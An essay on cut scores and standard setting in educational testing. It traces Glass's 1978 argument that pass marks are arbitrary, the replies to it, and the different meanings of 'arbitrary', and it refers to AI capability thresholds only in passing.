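# Are cut scores arbitrary? Glass's charge against standard setting, the replies, and AI capability thresholds

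## What a cut score is and how the dispute began

A cut score is a chosen point on a test's score scale. Examinees who reach it fall into one category, usually "pass", and those below it fall into another. Standard setting is the process of choosing that point. Schools, licensing boards and professional bodies do this regularly, mostly by asking panels of people who know the subject. Since the 1970s, specialists in educational measurement have argued over whether the result is based on anything more than the panel's opinion. The argument intensified in 1978, when the American education researcher Gene Glass concluded that every known method was arbitrary or started from arbitrary premises. Several specialists replied in the same journal issue. Critics now make a similar complaint about AI capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that an AI model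 requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

### Why a decision needs one

Tests usually produce many scores, but the decisions based on them have few outcomes. A candidate for a dental licence might earn any of two hundred marks, but the board either issues the licence or refuses it, so somewhere on the scale two neighbouring marks must lead to different decisions. Linn (2003), in *Performance Standards*, counts licensing and certification among the uses of a test that require a cut score.

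Many other uses of tests can do without a pass-fail cut score. Glass (1976) pointed out in *Standards and Criteria* that civil-service examiners rank the candidates and fill jobs from the top of the list. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils to track how the country's schools are doing, reports how many of them are "basic", "proficient" or "advanced", but nobody uses these labels to make decisions about individual pupils. Zieky and Perie observe in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that if passing people who deserve to fail did no harm, the best policy would be to pass everybody.

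A cut score can produce two kinds of mistake, and both usually do some harm. A false positive is a pass for someone who is not competent, and a false negative is a fail for someone who is. Raising the cut score reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Candidates near the line are the most likely to be misclassified. Linn notes that a candidate who barely passes has more in common with one who barely fails than with one who passes comfortably, and the two near the line could easily swap places on another version of the same test.

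A cut score should be based on a description of the performance it is meant to capture. *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek's 1996 training module, follows the measurement theorist Michael Kane in distinguishing the performance standard from the cut score. The performance standard is a description of the level of performance that someone has judged adequate for a purpose. The cut score is the numerical version of that standard. For instance, NAEP's "basic" reader in fourth grade should understand the overall meaning of a text suited to that grade and make simple inferences from it. That description holds whichever passages the test contains, but somebody has to work out how many marks such a reader would earn on a particular set of passages. If the passages are harder, the cut score should come down while the performance standard stays the same.

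A norm-referenced interpretation compares the examinee with a reference group. In Cizek's example, a board sets its pass mark one standard deviation below the group's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of the group will fail, however much they know. A criterion-referenced test is supposed to measure what a person can do, whatever others score. The two are easy to confuse. Arizona required students to reach a reading level of 9.0 to graduate. Glass found that 9.0 was the median score of ninth-graders on that test in September, so the requirement was norm-referenced even though it sounded like a description of reading ability.

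### Setting a cut score on ten questions

Many methods start from the borderline examinee, an imagined person who only just meets the performance standard. The judges estimate what this person would score.

William Angoff described the simplest way to set a cut score in 1971 and credited it to Ledyard Tucker. Each judge reads each question, or "item", and estimates the probability that the borderline examinee would answer it correctly. Judges who find probabilities awkward can imagine a hundred borderline examinees and guess how many would get the item right. The sum of the probabilities is the borderline examinee's expected score, and it becomes the judge's cut score. In an example from Shepard's 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, ten items at 0.8 each give a cut score of 8. Real judges' estimates vary more. If a judge instead gives 0.9 to four items, 0.8 to another four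 and 0.5 to the last two, the sum is 3.6 + 3.2 + 1.0 = 7.8, and since nobody can score 7.8, a candidate needs 8. The organisers then combine the judges' totals, for example by taking the mean or the median. Because the total is an expected score, an actual borderline examinee would have roughly an even chance of passing.

Leo Nedelsky's method is older, from 1954, and works only with multiple-choice items. The judge strikes out the options that the borderline examinee would recognise as wrong, on the assumption that this person then guesses at random among the rest. The chance of a correct answer is then one divided by the number of options left. Zieky and Perie give an example item about how well Marian Anderson sings. A judge might think the borderline examinee would reject "more well than" and "more better over" but hesitate between "better than" and "the best of". That leaves two options,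 so the item is worth 1/2. If the judge leaves two options on all ten items, the sum is 5.

The same judge could have rated those ten items at 0.8 each under Angoff's method, for a cut score of 8. Part of the gap arises because Nedelsky's method allows only the values 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for a four-option item, so a judge who thinks the right value is 0.8 cannot record it. To reach 8, the judge would have to rule out every wrong option on at least six of the items, even with only one wrong option left on each of the others. Judges seldom want to say that a borderline examinee is certain to get an item right, and Cizek reports Shepard's suggestion that this reluctance is one reason Nedelsky's method tends to give lower cut scores than other methods.

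Nedelsky himself thought the plain sum a mild standard. He called his borderline examinee the "F-D student", after the two lowest American grades, and set the pass mark at

M + kσ

where M is the sum of the reciprocals (averaged over the judges), σ is the spread to expect in the scores of students who guess in this way, and k is a number the judges agree on. For the ten items worth 1/2 each, σ is √(10 × 1/2 × 1/2), or about 1.6. With k at 0 the pass mark stays at 5. With k at 1 it goes to 6.6, in practice 7. Nedelsky reckoned that k = 0 would fail about half of the F-D students and k = 1 about 84 percent of them. He recommended starting near 1 and insisted that the judges settle k before anyone saw the students' scores. It is a sensible precaution, but the method still has a dial on it, and someone has to turn the dial.

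In Robert Ebel's 1972 method, judges sort the items into a grid of three levels of difficulty by four levels of relevance, from "essential" to "questionable". They then say what percentage of the items in each cell a borderline examinee would get right. Multiplying each percentage by the number of items in its cell and adding up the results gives the cut score.

In the contrasting-groups method, which Michael Zieky and Samuel Livingston proposed in 1977, teachers or supervisors sort examinees they know into qualified and unqualified groups, preferably without seeing their test scores. The cut score is usually the score at which an examinee is equally likely to belong to either group.

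All four methods depend on someone's judgment, and the people who use them say so. Shepard preferred Angoff's method because its dependence on judgment is the most obvious. Judges who fill in a complicated grid may get a false sense of precision, whereas Angoff's judges can tell that they are "pulling the probabilities from thin air", and Shepard thought it was good for them to feel uneasy about this.

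### How "criterion" came to mean "pass mark"

Psychologists had long used the word "criterion" for the outcome that a test is supposed to predict. If an employer picks cashiers with a test of manual dexterity, the criterion is how quickly and accurately they later work the till. Robert Glaser, a psychologist who studied instruction, told Glass in 1976 that he had meant the word in this sense when he introduced the term "criterion-referenced". The earliest use Glass could find was in a 1962 book chapter by Glaser and David Klaus. Glaser's better-known article of 1963 describes a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance. Each point on it corresponds to things that a learner at that point can do, so a teacher can use the score to see where a pupil stands without setting a pass mark.

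The pass mark came from a different source, Robert Mager's *Preparing Instructional Objectives*, also from 1962. The book taught teachers to write down what a pupil should be able to do after a lesson and the minimum acceptable performance. In one example, the student must solve at least seven simple linear equations in thirty minutes, but Mager did not explain why he chose seven.

W. James Popham, a specialist in instructional objectives, drew on both men. In 1969 he and T. R. Husek published what became one of the most cited papers on criterion-referenced testing. They wrote that such a test shows where a person stands with respect to some criterion, and they explained "criterion" as "performance standard", which was Mager's phrase. After that the two ideas were hard to separate. Teachers and testing experts began to say "setting the criterion" when they meant choosing a test's pass mark.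 At the 1976 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, four of the five papers in a symposium on criterion-referenced testing were about the cut-off score.

This history comes mainly from Glass, who took a side in the dispute and had Glaser's help, and it may be a little kind to Glaser. In one sentence of the 1963 article, Glaser calls for minimum levels of competence at the end of a course, which Glass describes as a lapse. In 1971 Glaser and Anthony Nitko wrote a definition that mentions "specified performance standards". Still, Glass seems right that criterion-referenced testing never required a pass mark. Other definitions from the same years don't include one, and Shepard and Linn both accept the point. A teacher can report that a pupil gets about 70 percent of a well-defined set of subtraction problems right without using a cut score. The teacher needs one only to declare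 the pupil a master or a non-master. Glass could therefore criticize cut scores without rejecting the tests, and he added a warning to his monograph so that nobody would think he rejected both.

### The competency laws and the 1978 exchange

In a classroom, a pupil who missed the cut score only had to do another worksheet. State governments made the consequences more serious during the 1970s by requiring tests of minimal competence, the least skill or knowledge a person needs to function adequately. The Florida Department of Education's *History of Florida's Statewide Assessment Program* begins with a 1968 law that required the state's education commissioner to use "all appropriate management tools, techniques, and practices" to make schools more effective. By the mid-1970s, Oregon and New Jersey were legislating to control who could graduate from high school. The board of education in Stamford,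 Connecticut, voted 6 to 2 to make applicants for teaching jobs "demonstrate mastery" of English, but its resolution did not specify how much English that required.

Berk's *Minimum Competency Testing* conveys the mood behind the tests by opening with a driver who collects a car after a brake repair and sees the brake light come on one block from the dealer. Supporters hoped the tests would restore the meaning of a high school diploma. Gorth and Perkins (1979), in *A Study of Minimum Competency Testing Programs*, counted 31 state programs at the end of June 1979, most of them developed since 1976, and found that four states had already seen lawsuits. Pipho (1980), in *State Minimum Competency Testing Programs*, puts the peak of the movement in 1977 and 1978. Pupils who scored below a pass mark could now be denied a diploma, where before they would have been sent back to a worksheet.

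Lorrie Shepard worried about where the marks came from before Glass did. In April 1976 she gave a paper in San Francisco, *Setting Standards* (1976), which raised the problem of deciding what combination of successes and failures across a whole test amounts to acceptable performance. Glass's project grew out of a suggestion to NAEP that it examine standards. The Carnegie Corporation paid for the work, and a conversation with Glaser in June 1976 gave it its direction. Sources give different dates for Glass's monograph. His own archive has 1976, but the Evaluation Center at Western Michigan University issued *Standards and Criteria* (1977) as number 10 of its occasional papers in December 1977. Number 11, issued the same month, was *Performance Standards* (1977) by Burton, a colleague who had helped Glass develop the topic. The version that set off the dispute appeared under the same title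 as Glass's monograph in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in 1978.

Seven people responded in that issue, including three whom Glass had criticized. Popham, whom Glass blamed for the confusion over "criterion", argued that a standard can be a matter of judgment without being capricious. This became the most widely adopted reply. Ronald Hambleton, whose earlier work Glass had faulted for taking the cut score as given, defended the use of cut scores in teaching. James Block also denied that standards need be capricious. In 1972 he had run an experiment to find the best mastery level for a matrix algebra lesson, and Glass had criticized his conclusions in detail. The philosopher Michael Scriven held that a flawed standard is better than none, as he had already told Glass in conversation.

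The other three are harder to count as opponents. Nancy Burton doubted that anyone could work out which school skills a successful life requires, which is consistent with Glass's view. Robert Linn wrote about the demands of standard setting and the caution it needs, and in 2003 he was still arguing against performance standards where no decision depends on them. Henry Levin, an economist of education, asked whether such standards had any substance or were mostly image.

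Some of the disagreement may have come from people picturing different tests. Shepard, who worked at the same university as Glass, recalled in 1980 that Glass had been thinking of large-scale assessments and minimum-competency tests, not teachers' own quizzes, but hadn't told his readers so. Hambleton's defence was about instruction, where teachers can soon correct a wrong decision.

Cizek wrote that the debate "was as short as it was intense". Standard setting continued afterwards without an agreed theory, although by 1986 Ronald Berk had listed 38 methods for doing it.

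## Glass's argument, premise by premise

Glass never set out his argument in steps. His monograph moves between the history of the word "criterion", a survey of six families of method, some digs at utilitarians and psychotherapists, and a closing proposal for doing without cut scores. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Competence is a continuum with no natural break in it.
2. Every known method of choosing a cut score relies on somebody's judgment at some step, or borrows a cut score that somebody set elsewhere.
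3. Nothing in psychology tells the judges where to draw the line, and they disagree widely. So every cut score is arbitrary.
4. Arbitrary cut scores have large effects that are hard to predict.
5. Test scores have other uses that are less arbitrary. So people should avoid cut scores on criterion-referenced tests.

Glass starts out milder than this. In a passage that Linn quotes from the 1978 article, he offers a choice between making cut scores less arbitrary and giving them up for "ways of using test data that are less arbitrary". By the end of the monograph he keeps only the second option, and calls setting performance standards by known methods "a waste of time or worse". His justification for the change has to come from the survey of methods in between.

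The least disputed part of Glass's argument is that achievement lies on a continuum. Glass took the idea from Glaser, and Linn reports that measurement specialists generally think of achievement this way. Shepard makes an exception for tiny domains such as single-digit addition, where a child may either have the skill or lack it. A few statisticians built models in which every examinee is either a complete master or a nonmaster, but Cizek passes over them because they had found little use in competency testing. Even if skill rises smoothly, its effects could change sharply at some point, just as water cools smoothly but freezes at one temperature. Glass considered this and thought such changes would be rare in education.

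### Other people's scores

California created an exam that let students leave high school as early as age sixteen. The state set the pass mark at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors, so about half of those seniors would have failed. The choice of pass mark hardly depended on the questions, since any test has a 50th percentile.

Glass did not object to comparing examinees with each other, and he thought comparisons were the only convincing evidence in education. He objected that supporters of criterion-referenced tests had promoted them by attacking norm-referenced ones, so they could hardly use a norm to set the pass mark. He called this "a mild embarrassment" for them. Shepard describes Glass as accepting the California mark, but Hambleton and two colleagues rejected it, asking what anyone could say in favor of a procedure in which a person's result depends on who else takes the test.

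Shepard had herself warned in *Setting Standards* against confusing a performance standard with a mark that passes a preset share of candidates, but she defended California's use of a percentile. The state had taken it from a representative sample of seniors, so the mark would not depend on who took the exam on a given day, and seniors were the right comparison group for early leavers. Shepard also asked what would have happened if judges had set the mark by studying the questions. If it had turned out to be the 75th percentile of seniors, people would have said that it defeated the purpose of the law. If it had been the 15th, they would have worried that the exam was letting incompetent students out of school. Judges who know the typical range of scores might as well discuss the percentile directly.

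This seems a fair defence of using norms, but it doesn't justify California's figure of 50. Shepard's reasons rule out 15 and 75, but they would support 45 or 55 just as well.

### Counting backwards from 100 percent

Glass gave this name to a habit he thought was everywhere. A teacher writes an objective and a question to test it. The objective is important, or the teacher wouldn't have written it, so everyone should get the question right. Then the teacher remembers that people misread questions and make slips, and sets the passing score somewhat below 100 percent. Ralph Tyler, a leading figure in American educational evaluation, wrote in 1973 that a child has mastered a skill when the child performs it correctly 85 percent of the time, allowing 15 percent for "lapses common to all people". Others allowed 5 or 20 percent. One expert told Glass that he always set the mark at two-thirds because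 he was a sort of "liberal guy", and another was proud of holding out for 90 percent.

Shepard points out that competent adults make mistakes when they balance a checkbook and that any test contains some error of its own, which is a reason to set the cut score below 100%. But deciding how far below means weighing wrongful passes against wrongful failures, as with any other cut score.

A difference of a few points in the cut score can greatly change how many examinees pass. Glass imagines one expert who sets the mark at 95 percent, which 10 percent of examinees reach, and another who sets it at 90 percent, which 50 percent reach. This would happen if the scores followed a bell curve centred on 90 with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the curve were centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 15, about 5 and 9 percent would pass. An expert who picks a percentage before anyone has taken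 the test doesn't know how the scores will be distributed.

The percentage also means little without seeing the questions. Glass found two items on a national reading test that measured the same narrow skill, recognising the sound spelled "ir". Among second-graders, 88 percent could pick out the word "girl" in one item, while 56 percent could pick out "firm" from "form" and "farm" in the other. Pupils would average almost nine correct on ten items like the first, but between five and six on ten like the second, so a rule of "eight out of ten" would be easy to meet on the first test and hard to meet on the second. In New Jersey, seventh-graders averaged 86 percent on addition problems set out vertically and 46 percent on problems set out horizontally.

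These examples are strong evidence against Tyler's 85 percent and against Mager's practice of writing the pass mark into the objective. They are weak evidence against Angoff's and Ebel's methods, because judges using those methods go through the actual questions and allow for their difficulty.

### Borrowing a pass mark

A tester could also start with people whom somebody else has already judged competent. For example, the tester could give a new test to estate agents licensed by a state and use their scores to set the cut score. Glass admitted that he knew of hardly anyone who did this, but the idea was obvious and he wanted to rule it out.

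The two tests won't agree perfectly, so wherever the tester puts the cut score, some licensed agents will fall below it and some people who failed the licensing exam will score above it. Somebody has to decide which kind of mistake matters more.

The other difficulty is a regress, because the licensing board also had to choose its mark somehow. If the board had a sound method, the tester could apply that method directly to the new test instead of borrowing the mark. If it had no sound method, its mark isn't worth borrowing. If it borrowed its mark from a third test, the same problem arises for that test's mark. The monograph opens with an anonymous verse about this, in which big criteria have little criteria on their backs and "little criteria have littler still".

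In practice the regress stops at some board's decision, and Glass had a low opinion of these decisions. Written driving tests usually required a score of about 90 percent. He thought it completely arbitrary whether the permitted number of errors was two, five or ten, and saw little reason to believe that doubling it would make the roads more dangerous. He wrote that supply and demand for labour almost entirely determined the pass mark for barbers, dentists and physicians.

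Glass gives no figures for this last claim, but Shepard later retold two cases that fit it. Georgia wrote a teacher certification test that covered only minimal content and set the passing mark at the least a teacher could know. It then lowered the mark by three standard errors of measurement, which is three times the typical chance error in a person's score. Even so, too few teachers passed to fill the jobs, so the state replaced the mark with one that gave roughly the number it wanted. The committee for the national landscape architecture exam switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's because the state boards expected more people to pass.

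The regress shows that a borrowed mark is no better justified than the original, but it doesn't show that the original is unjustified, and two cases and an assertion are thin evidence about licensing as a whole. Linn thinks licensing boards are in a better position than most, because they have a definite task, protecting the public from incompetent practitioners, and often know how many candidates passed in earlier years. Considering labour supply isn't absurd either, since a state that is short of teachers still has to staff its classes. But the pass mark then partly reflects the shortage, so it isn't simply the line between competent and incompetent teachers, which was Glass's point. He objected only to the pass mark, and accepted that licensing tests usually predict something worthwhile and that the law required them to.

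The contrasting-groups method of 1977 isn't in the monograph's survey, but it has a similar problem because its cut score depends on teachers' opinions about which pupils are competent. Shepard shows that if teachers put doubtful pupils in the unqualified group, the cut score rises. In New Jersey, the two groups' scores on an eleventh-grade mathematics test overlapped so much that the statistically chosen cut score passed everybody. This may have happened because the weakest pupils had already dropped out, so the pupils teachers called unqualified were only doubtful cases.

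### The typist and the parent

In Angoff's, Nedelsky's and Ebel's methods, judges have to imagine someone with minimal competence. Glass doubted that there was anything definite to imagine. He argued that plenty of successful parents read below any level one might name as the minimum for success as a parent. Similarly, for any typing speed above zero, some people type more slowly and still work as secretaries. A board that insists on naming a minimum speed has to decide how many such exceptions it will tolerate, and Glass called this an arbitrary judgment.

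He granted that anyone can recognise the complete absence of a skill, as when a person types zero words per minute. It doesn't follow that anyone can identify the level below which people will fail at a job or in life.

Glass supports this with several comparisons. Toxicologists had given up the idea of a "minimal lethal dose" decades earlier. Psychotherapists have no clear test for when a client is cured, and Glass suspected that 99 percent of therapies end for some other reason, such as the client running out of money, getting a divorce or growing tired of talking to the therapist. The statistician John Tukey suggested a comparison with the Double-Crostic, a word puzzle in which the answers to the clues also spell out a quotation. A solver may know only half a dozen of the fifty or sixty answers at first and still finish, because each answer helps with the others. It would be silly to specify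 how many a solver must know at the start.

The counterexamples refute the strict claim that nobody below a certain level can succeed, but a pass mark doesn't have to rest on that claim. A secretarial college might believe only that very few people who type below 30 words a minute can keep up with the work. Applicants below that speed who could have managed are false negatives, and the college has to decide how many of them it is willing to turn away. That takes judgment, but the college can look at how its past students did. Even with the Double-Crostic, one could count how often people finish after starting with two answers and after starting with twenty.

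The two examples also seem unequal. Nobody has much idea how reading ability affects success as a parent, whereas an office manager has a fair idea of how much typing there is to do. Glass anticipated the objection that minimum levels make more sense in job training than in general education, and he dismissed it as "a distinction without an essential difference". But the difference seems essential for the typist, because the amount of typing limits which speeds an employer could reasonably require, even if it doesn't determine an exact one.

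Glass's second complaint about minimal competence was that judges "disagree wildly" over it, though he acknowledged that little research existed. His main evidence was a 1976 study by Andrew and Hecht in which judges asked for far more correct answers under Ebel's method than under Nedelsky's. This is a disagreement between methods. The better evidence on whether judges using the same method disagree came later. Shepard cites three studies from 1980 that found considerable differences between individual judges, though panel averages tend to be close.

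In one of the two remaining families of methods in the survey, the tester chooses the cut score that minimises the combined harm from false positives and false negatives. In the other, the tester chooses the cut score that leads to the best results later. Glass replied that in both cases somebody has to supply the weights.

### What a survey can prove

The failure of six families of methods does not prove that a seventh would fail. Glass seems to have known this. His best-known sentence, in which he calls every method arbitrary, begins "To my knowledge" and covers only the attempts made by then.

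The premise that every method depends on judgment has nevertheless held up well. In 1976 Ronald Berk proposed a way to avoid judging who is competent, by comparing the scores of pupils who had been taught the material with the scores of pupils who had not. Shepard pointed out that somebody must still decide whether the teaching was effective. In a method from 1980, Willem Hofstee asked judges for the highest and lowest cut scores and failure rates they could accept, then used a formula to find a compromise, but all four numbers are judgments. By 1996, when there were dozens of methods, Cizek stated as plain fact that all standard setting requires human judgment. This is to be expected, because a pass mark expresses what is good enough for some purpose, and test scores alone cannot settle what people ought to be satisfied with.

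Glass's stronger claim, that standard setting is inherently arbitrary, requires the premise that nothing constrains the judges, and his support for this premise is much weaker. He showed that nobody had justified a particular number and that many experts picked numbers with almost no thought. It doesn't follow that a careful panel with a clear purpose would have no good reasons for its choice.

Glass's harshest phrase also appears in a narrower context than its later fame suggests. Cizek quotes him as calling the decisions in standard setting "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". In the monograph, Glass uses these words while complaining about statisticians who took the cut score as given and worked out how to classify people accurately around it. He asks why anyone should care about their precision if the decision to pass 30 percent or 80 percent of examinees is capricious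 and unexamined. This part of the charge concerns bad habits, since people can examine a decision they have left unexamined.

Still, critics had some reason for reading him as making the stronger claim. He also wrote, without the qualifier "to my knowledge", that licensing tests "permit no sensible, non-arbitrary demarcation" between the competent and the incompetent.

### From "arbitrary" to "avoid"

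Even if every cut score is arbitrary, it doesn't follow that people should stop using them. Glass himself writes that "arbitrariness is no bogeyman" and that nobody should shrink from a necessary task because it involves arbitrary decisions. His advice therefore depends on the last two premises, about consequences and alternatives.

Glass illustrates the consequences with a large Florida school district, which decided in the summer of 1975 that it was classifying too many pupils as "mentally retarded", the official term at the time. The old rule was an IQ below 75, which covered about 10 percent of pupils. The district replaced it with a professional association's definition, which required a pupil to fall below the cut-off on several measures at once, as very few pupils do. In September the special classes emptied and their pupils moved into ordinary classrooms, where the teachers had neither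 the training nor the materials to teach them. After a chaotic month the district went back to the old rule.

The story shows that moving a cut score can do serious damage, but it is less clear that arbitrariness was to blame. An IQ of 75 was as arbitrary as the new definition, and it had not caused that kind of chaos, although it may have put many children in the wrong class. The immediate trouble came from a sudden change, and Glass suspected that its designers had little idea how many pupils it would affect. The district could have counted them over the summer by applying the new definition to its existing records. So the example supports testing a cut score before using it at least as well as it supports having none.

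The premise about alternatives is true of some uses of tests and false of others. NAEP doesn't need a cut score to report whether scores have gone up or down, which is how Glass preferred to use test data, but a licensing board does need one. High school diplomas are in between. A state could abolish its graduation test and rely on course grades, but teachers' pass marks are also cut scores, and they probably get less scrutiny.

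### Where the replies aim

The main replies in 1978 disputed later steps in Glass's argument. None of them relied on denying the continuum, and Shepard reports that everyone in the field accepted that standard setting depends on judgment.

Scriven disputed the inference from "arbitrary" to "avoid". He conceded that existing methods were distressingly arbitrary but still preferred a flawed standard to none. Popham and Hambleton made the same point alongside their other arguments. In *Cut scores and democracy*, the education historian Sherman Dorn distinguishes two versions of it. Popham stressed the educational benefits that schools would lose without minimum-competency tests. Scriven, discussing admissions tests, argued that a test only has to predict well enough to support a decision. Dorn isn't sure he is being entirely fair to them, but he thinks both assume that the case for a cut score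 depends on its consequences. On that view, the cut score would be justified even if the first three premises were all true.

Hambleton also challenged the evidence about disagreement. According to Shepard, he argued that different methods define mastery differently, so we should expect them to produce different cut scores, and the gap doesn't show that any of them is invalid. If Hambleton is right, Andrew and Hecht's result gives less support to the premise that the judges had nothing to guide them.

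Popham and Block disputed Glass's intermediate conclusion that every cut score is arbitrary. Their distinction between judgment and caprice works only if "arbitrary" has more than one meaning. Shepard thought much of the debate had centred on two meanings of the word, only one of which implies a thoughtless or whimsical decision.

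## Judgmental, capricious, underdetermined: what "arbitrary" means

Popham accepted that people set cut scores by judgment and denied that this was a fault. According to Shepard, Popham argued that educators who rely on judgment can still arrive at reasonable and defensible standards. Cizek says Glass's opponents argued either that standard setting was not arbitrary or that it was not arbitrary in the sense of capricious.

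The history of the word gives Popham some support. "Arbitrary" comes from the Latin *arbiter*, a judge, and Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* explains that in English it first described decisions, such as punishments, that the law left to a judge's discretion. Today it can also mean "by chance or whim". In the older sense, any cut score set by Angoff's method is arbitrary, because the method consists of asking judges. But people who complain that a pass mark is arbitrary usually mean more than that somebody decided it.

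Popham gave up little by admitting the role of judgment, because other specialists had already done so. Richard Jaeger spoke at the same San Francisco meeting as Shepard in April 1976. He had planned to divide the methods of standard setting into "judgmental models" and "empirical models", but by the time he wrote *Measurement Consequences of Selected Standard-Setting Models*, he thought the division had no merit. "All standard-setting is judgmental," he wrote, arguing that no amount of data can replace deciding which performances are acceptable. He thought the methods differed only in how close the information behind the judgment was to the test performance. Angoff's judges look at the test questions, for example, while a school might look at how people with various scores fare later in life.

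Two decades later, Hambleton (1999) was still defending judgment in *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process*. He points out that educators also use judgment to write curricula, choose textbooks and select teaching methods, so its presence is no reason to disparage a performance standard. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks judgment is a defect in itself, but a weaker one to Glass, who worried about the consequences of poor judgment. A poorly chosen cut score can deny a student a diploma by a single mark, while a poorly chosen textbook rarely does and can be replaced the following year.

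### Four cases and a third meaning

Popham's two meanings don't cover every complaint about a cut score. Suppose a town council sets a limit of 30 miles per hour on a residential street. The council has to weigh pedestrians' safety against drivers' time, so the limit is judgmental. It isn't capricious, because both considerations are relevant to a speed limit. They rule out 5 and 70 but don't favor 30 over 28 or 33. The limit is therefore underdetermined, meaning that the reasons narrow the choice to a range but don't determine a point within it. The council probably settles on 30 because a round number is easy to remember, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to how dangerous it is to drive at 33.

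Similarly, legislators who set a voting age have to judge how much maturity a voter needs, and any plausible answer rules out 6 and 40. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because the government was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Austria has let 16-year-olds vote since 2007. People disagree about which age is better, but few would call either choice capricious.

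Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described this kind of choice in his dissent in the 1928 Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas & Electric v. Coleman*. The law has to fix a point between childhood and maturity, or between day and night. Taken by itself, the point looks arbitrary, because it could nearly as well be a little to one side. Holmes would have accepted the legislature's choice unless it was "very wide of any reasonable mark".

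The expert who always required two-thirds correct because he was a "liberal guy" used judgment too, and he had a reason of sorts, since he wanted to be generous. But Glass complained that experts like him didn't ask whether the questions would be "abstruse or obvious". The expert's rule is capricious because he would have chosen the same number whatever the test contained.

People can be capricious in this sense even when they are serious. Florida set the pass marks on its competency test at the customary 70 percent in both reading and mathematics. About 10 percent of pupils failed reading and 38 percent failed mathematics. Because nobody had considered the difficulty of the questions when setting the marks, the state spent heavily on extra mathematics teaching without knowing whether its pupils were worse at mathematics or the mathematics questions were just harder.

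A cut score drawn from a hat is capricious but not judgmental, except in the choice of which numbers went into the hat. So a cut score can have either property without the other. Caprice may not always be harmful, either. If a careful panel had narrowed its choice to the marks from 64 to 68 and could find no reason to prefer one of them, it would be hard to fault the panel for drawing one from a hat, though candidates who then failed by a mark might object. It is wrong to let chance or habit settle the question when the panel could have settled it with reasons.

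Nobody can therefore tell from the number alone whether a cut score is capricious. A careful panel might choose two-thirds on a test where the liberal guy would also have required two-thirds. Calling a score capricious is a criticism of how somebody chose it, while calling it underdetermined describes how far the available reasons constrain the choice.

### Does the reply answer Glass?

Glass used "arbitrary" in all three senses. He complained that counting backwards from 100 percent was "subject to whim and idiosyncrasy", which is a charge of caprice. He objected to weighing false positives against false negatives because somebody has to supply the weights. This makes the weights judgmental, and perhaps underdetermined, but not necessarily capricious. His remark about the number of errors allowed in driving tests is about underdetermination.

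Glass used "arbitrary" in two senses when he concluded that every attempt to derive a cut score "is either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". The rules of thumb are arbitrary in the sense of being capricious, while the premises of Angoff's method are arbitrary in the sense that people have to judge them. If the word means "judgmental" throughout, Glass's conclusion is true, but Popham could agree with it and carry on setting standards. If it means "capricious" throughout, Glass hadn't shown that the conclusion was true of panels using the formal methods.

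The reply exposes a real gap in Glass's argument, but he did not rely only on the step from judgment to caprice. He called the underlying decision "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined", and he would hardly have needed the second word if he had thought all judgment was capricious. He also had evidence of caprice from the experts he had talked to and the teaching objectives he had read, and Popham's distinction does not explain that evidence away.

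Popham was also poorly placed to make this reply. Glass quotes from Popham's 1973 manual for teachers, which tells them to set performance standards before they begin teaching. In one example, a pupil must be able to solve "ten of fifteen perimeter problems". Popham gives no reason in the passage for choosing ten. The resulting standard is two-thirds, the same as the liberal guy's.

Popham seems right that people can set a defensible standard by judgment, but it doesn't follow that they usually do. A state that wants to defend a particular pass mark still has to show that its own panel had reasons for it.

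Underdetermination gives Glass a better argument than either of the meanings in the original debate. Suppose a panel has excellent reasons for putting the cut score somewhere between 62 and 70 on a hundred-mark test, but no reason to prefer any point in that range. If candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, about 79 percent of them will reach 62 and 50 percent will reach 70. The results of about 29 percent of candidates therefore depend on a choice that the panel's reasons don't settle. Popham could truthfully say that the cut score was judgmental but not capricious, since nobody acted on a whim, but that wouldn't explain why a candidate who scored 66 should pass or fail.

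This reading also makes more sense of Glass's advice that "less arbitrariness is safer". Ranges can be wide or narrow, and a panel can often narrow one by finding out more. Shepard describes a teacher who can't decide whether the pass mark for a course should be 60 or 65 percent. The teacher can read the papers of the students who scored in between and see whether they consistently know the answers to the most fundamental questions. If they mostly do, 60 looks better, and if they don't, the teacher has a reason to choose 65. But if some students at 61 know the fundamentals and some at 64 don't, the teacher still won't know where to put the mark.

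Shepard also writes that judges with different expectations produce many different standards, all of them defensible, so there will always be alternatives to whichever cut score the organisers adopt.

### How much care is enough?

Supporters of cut scores came to rest much of their case on procedure. Cizek even defined standard setting as properly following a rational system of rules that ends in a number. Hambleton held that any defense of a performance standard begins with the whole process that produced it. He would have doubts about a panel whose members were there because they lived near the meeting site, knew the coordinator or had demanded a place, or about a panel that had too little time. The first time NAEP set performance standards, the panel had too little time, and the organisers had to recall 60 panelists from around the country for another meeting.

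Hambleton himself calls the composition of a panel "arbitrary", but adds that the agency should be able to show that it considered the matter and had a rationale. He seems to mean that the choice is underdetermined, because there is no formula for how many of the fifteen or twenty members should be teachers, though some panels would plainly be bad.

One example of a careful procedure comes from the year of the dispute. On October 17, 1978, Educational Testing Service, which produces many American examinations, brought together members of the insurance profession at O'Hare Airport in Chicago to recommend cut scores for licensing exams used by seven states. The panelists spent half an hour discussing what a minimally competent agent must know to protect the public, while a test developer listed their answers on a blackboard. They practised on eight sample questions before rating the real ones,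 using a version of Angoff's method that limited each estimate to 5, 20, 40, 60, 75, 90 or 95 percent.

The organisers had deliberately left out 70 because it is a traditional pass mark, and they expected judges to pick it too often for that reason alone. This guarded against the habit that had given Florida its pass marks. But the organisers also centred the scale on 60, because past candidates had answered about 60 percent of the questions correctly. A judge who is unsure about a question may drift towards the middle of the scale, which would pull the cut score towards the average of earlier candidates, something Angoff's method doesn't call for.

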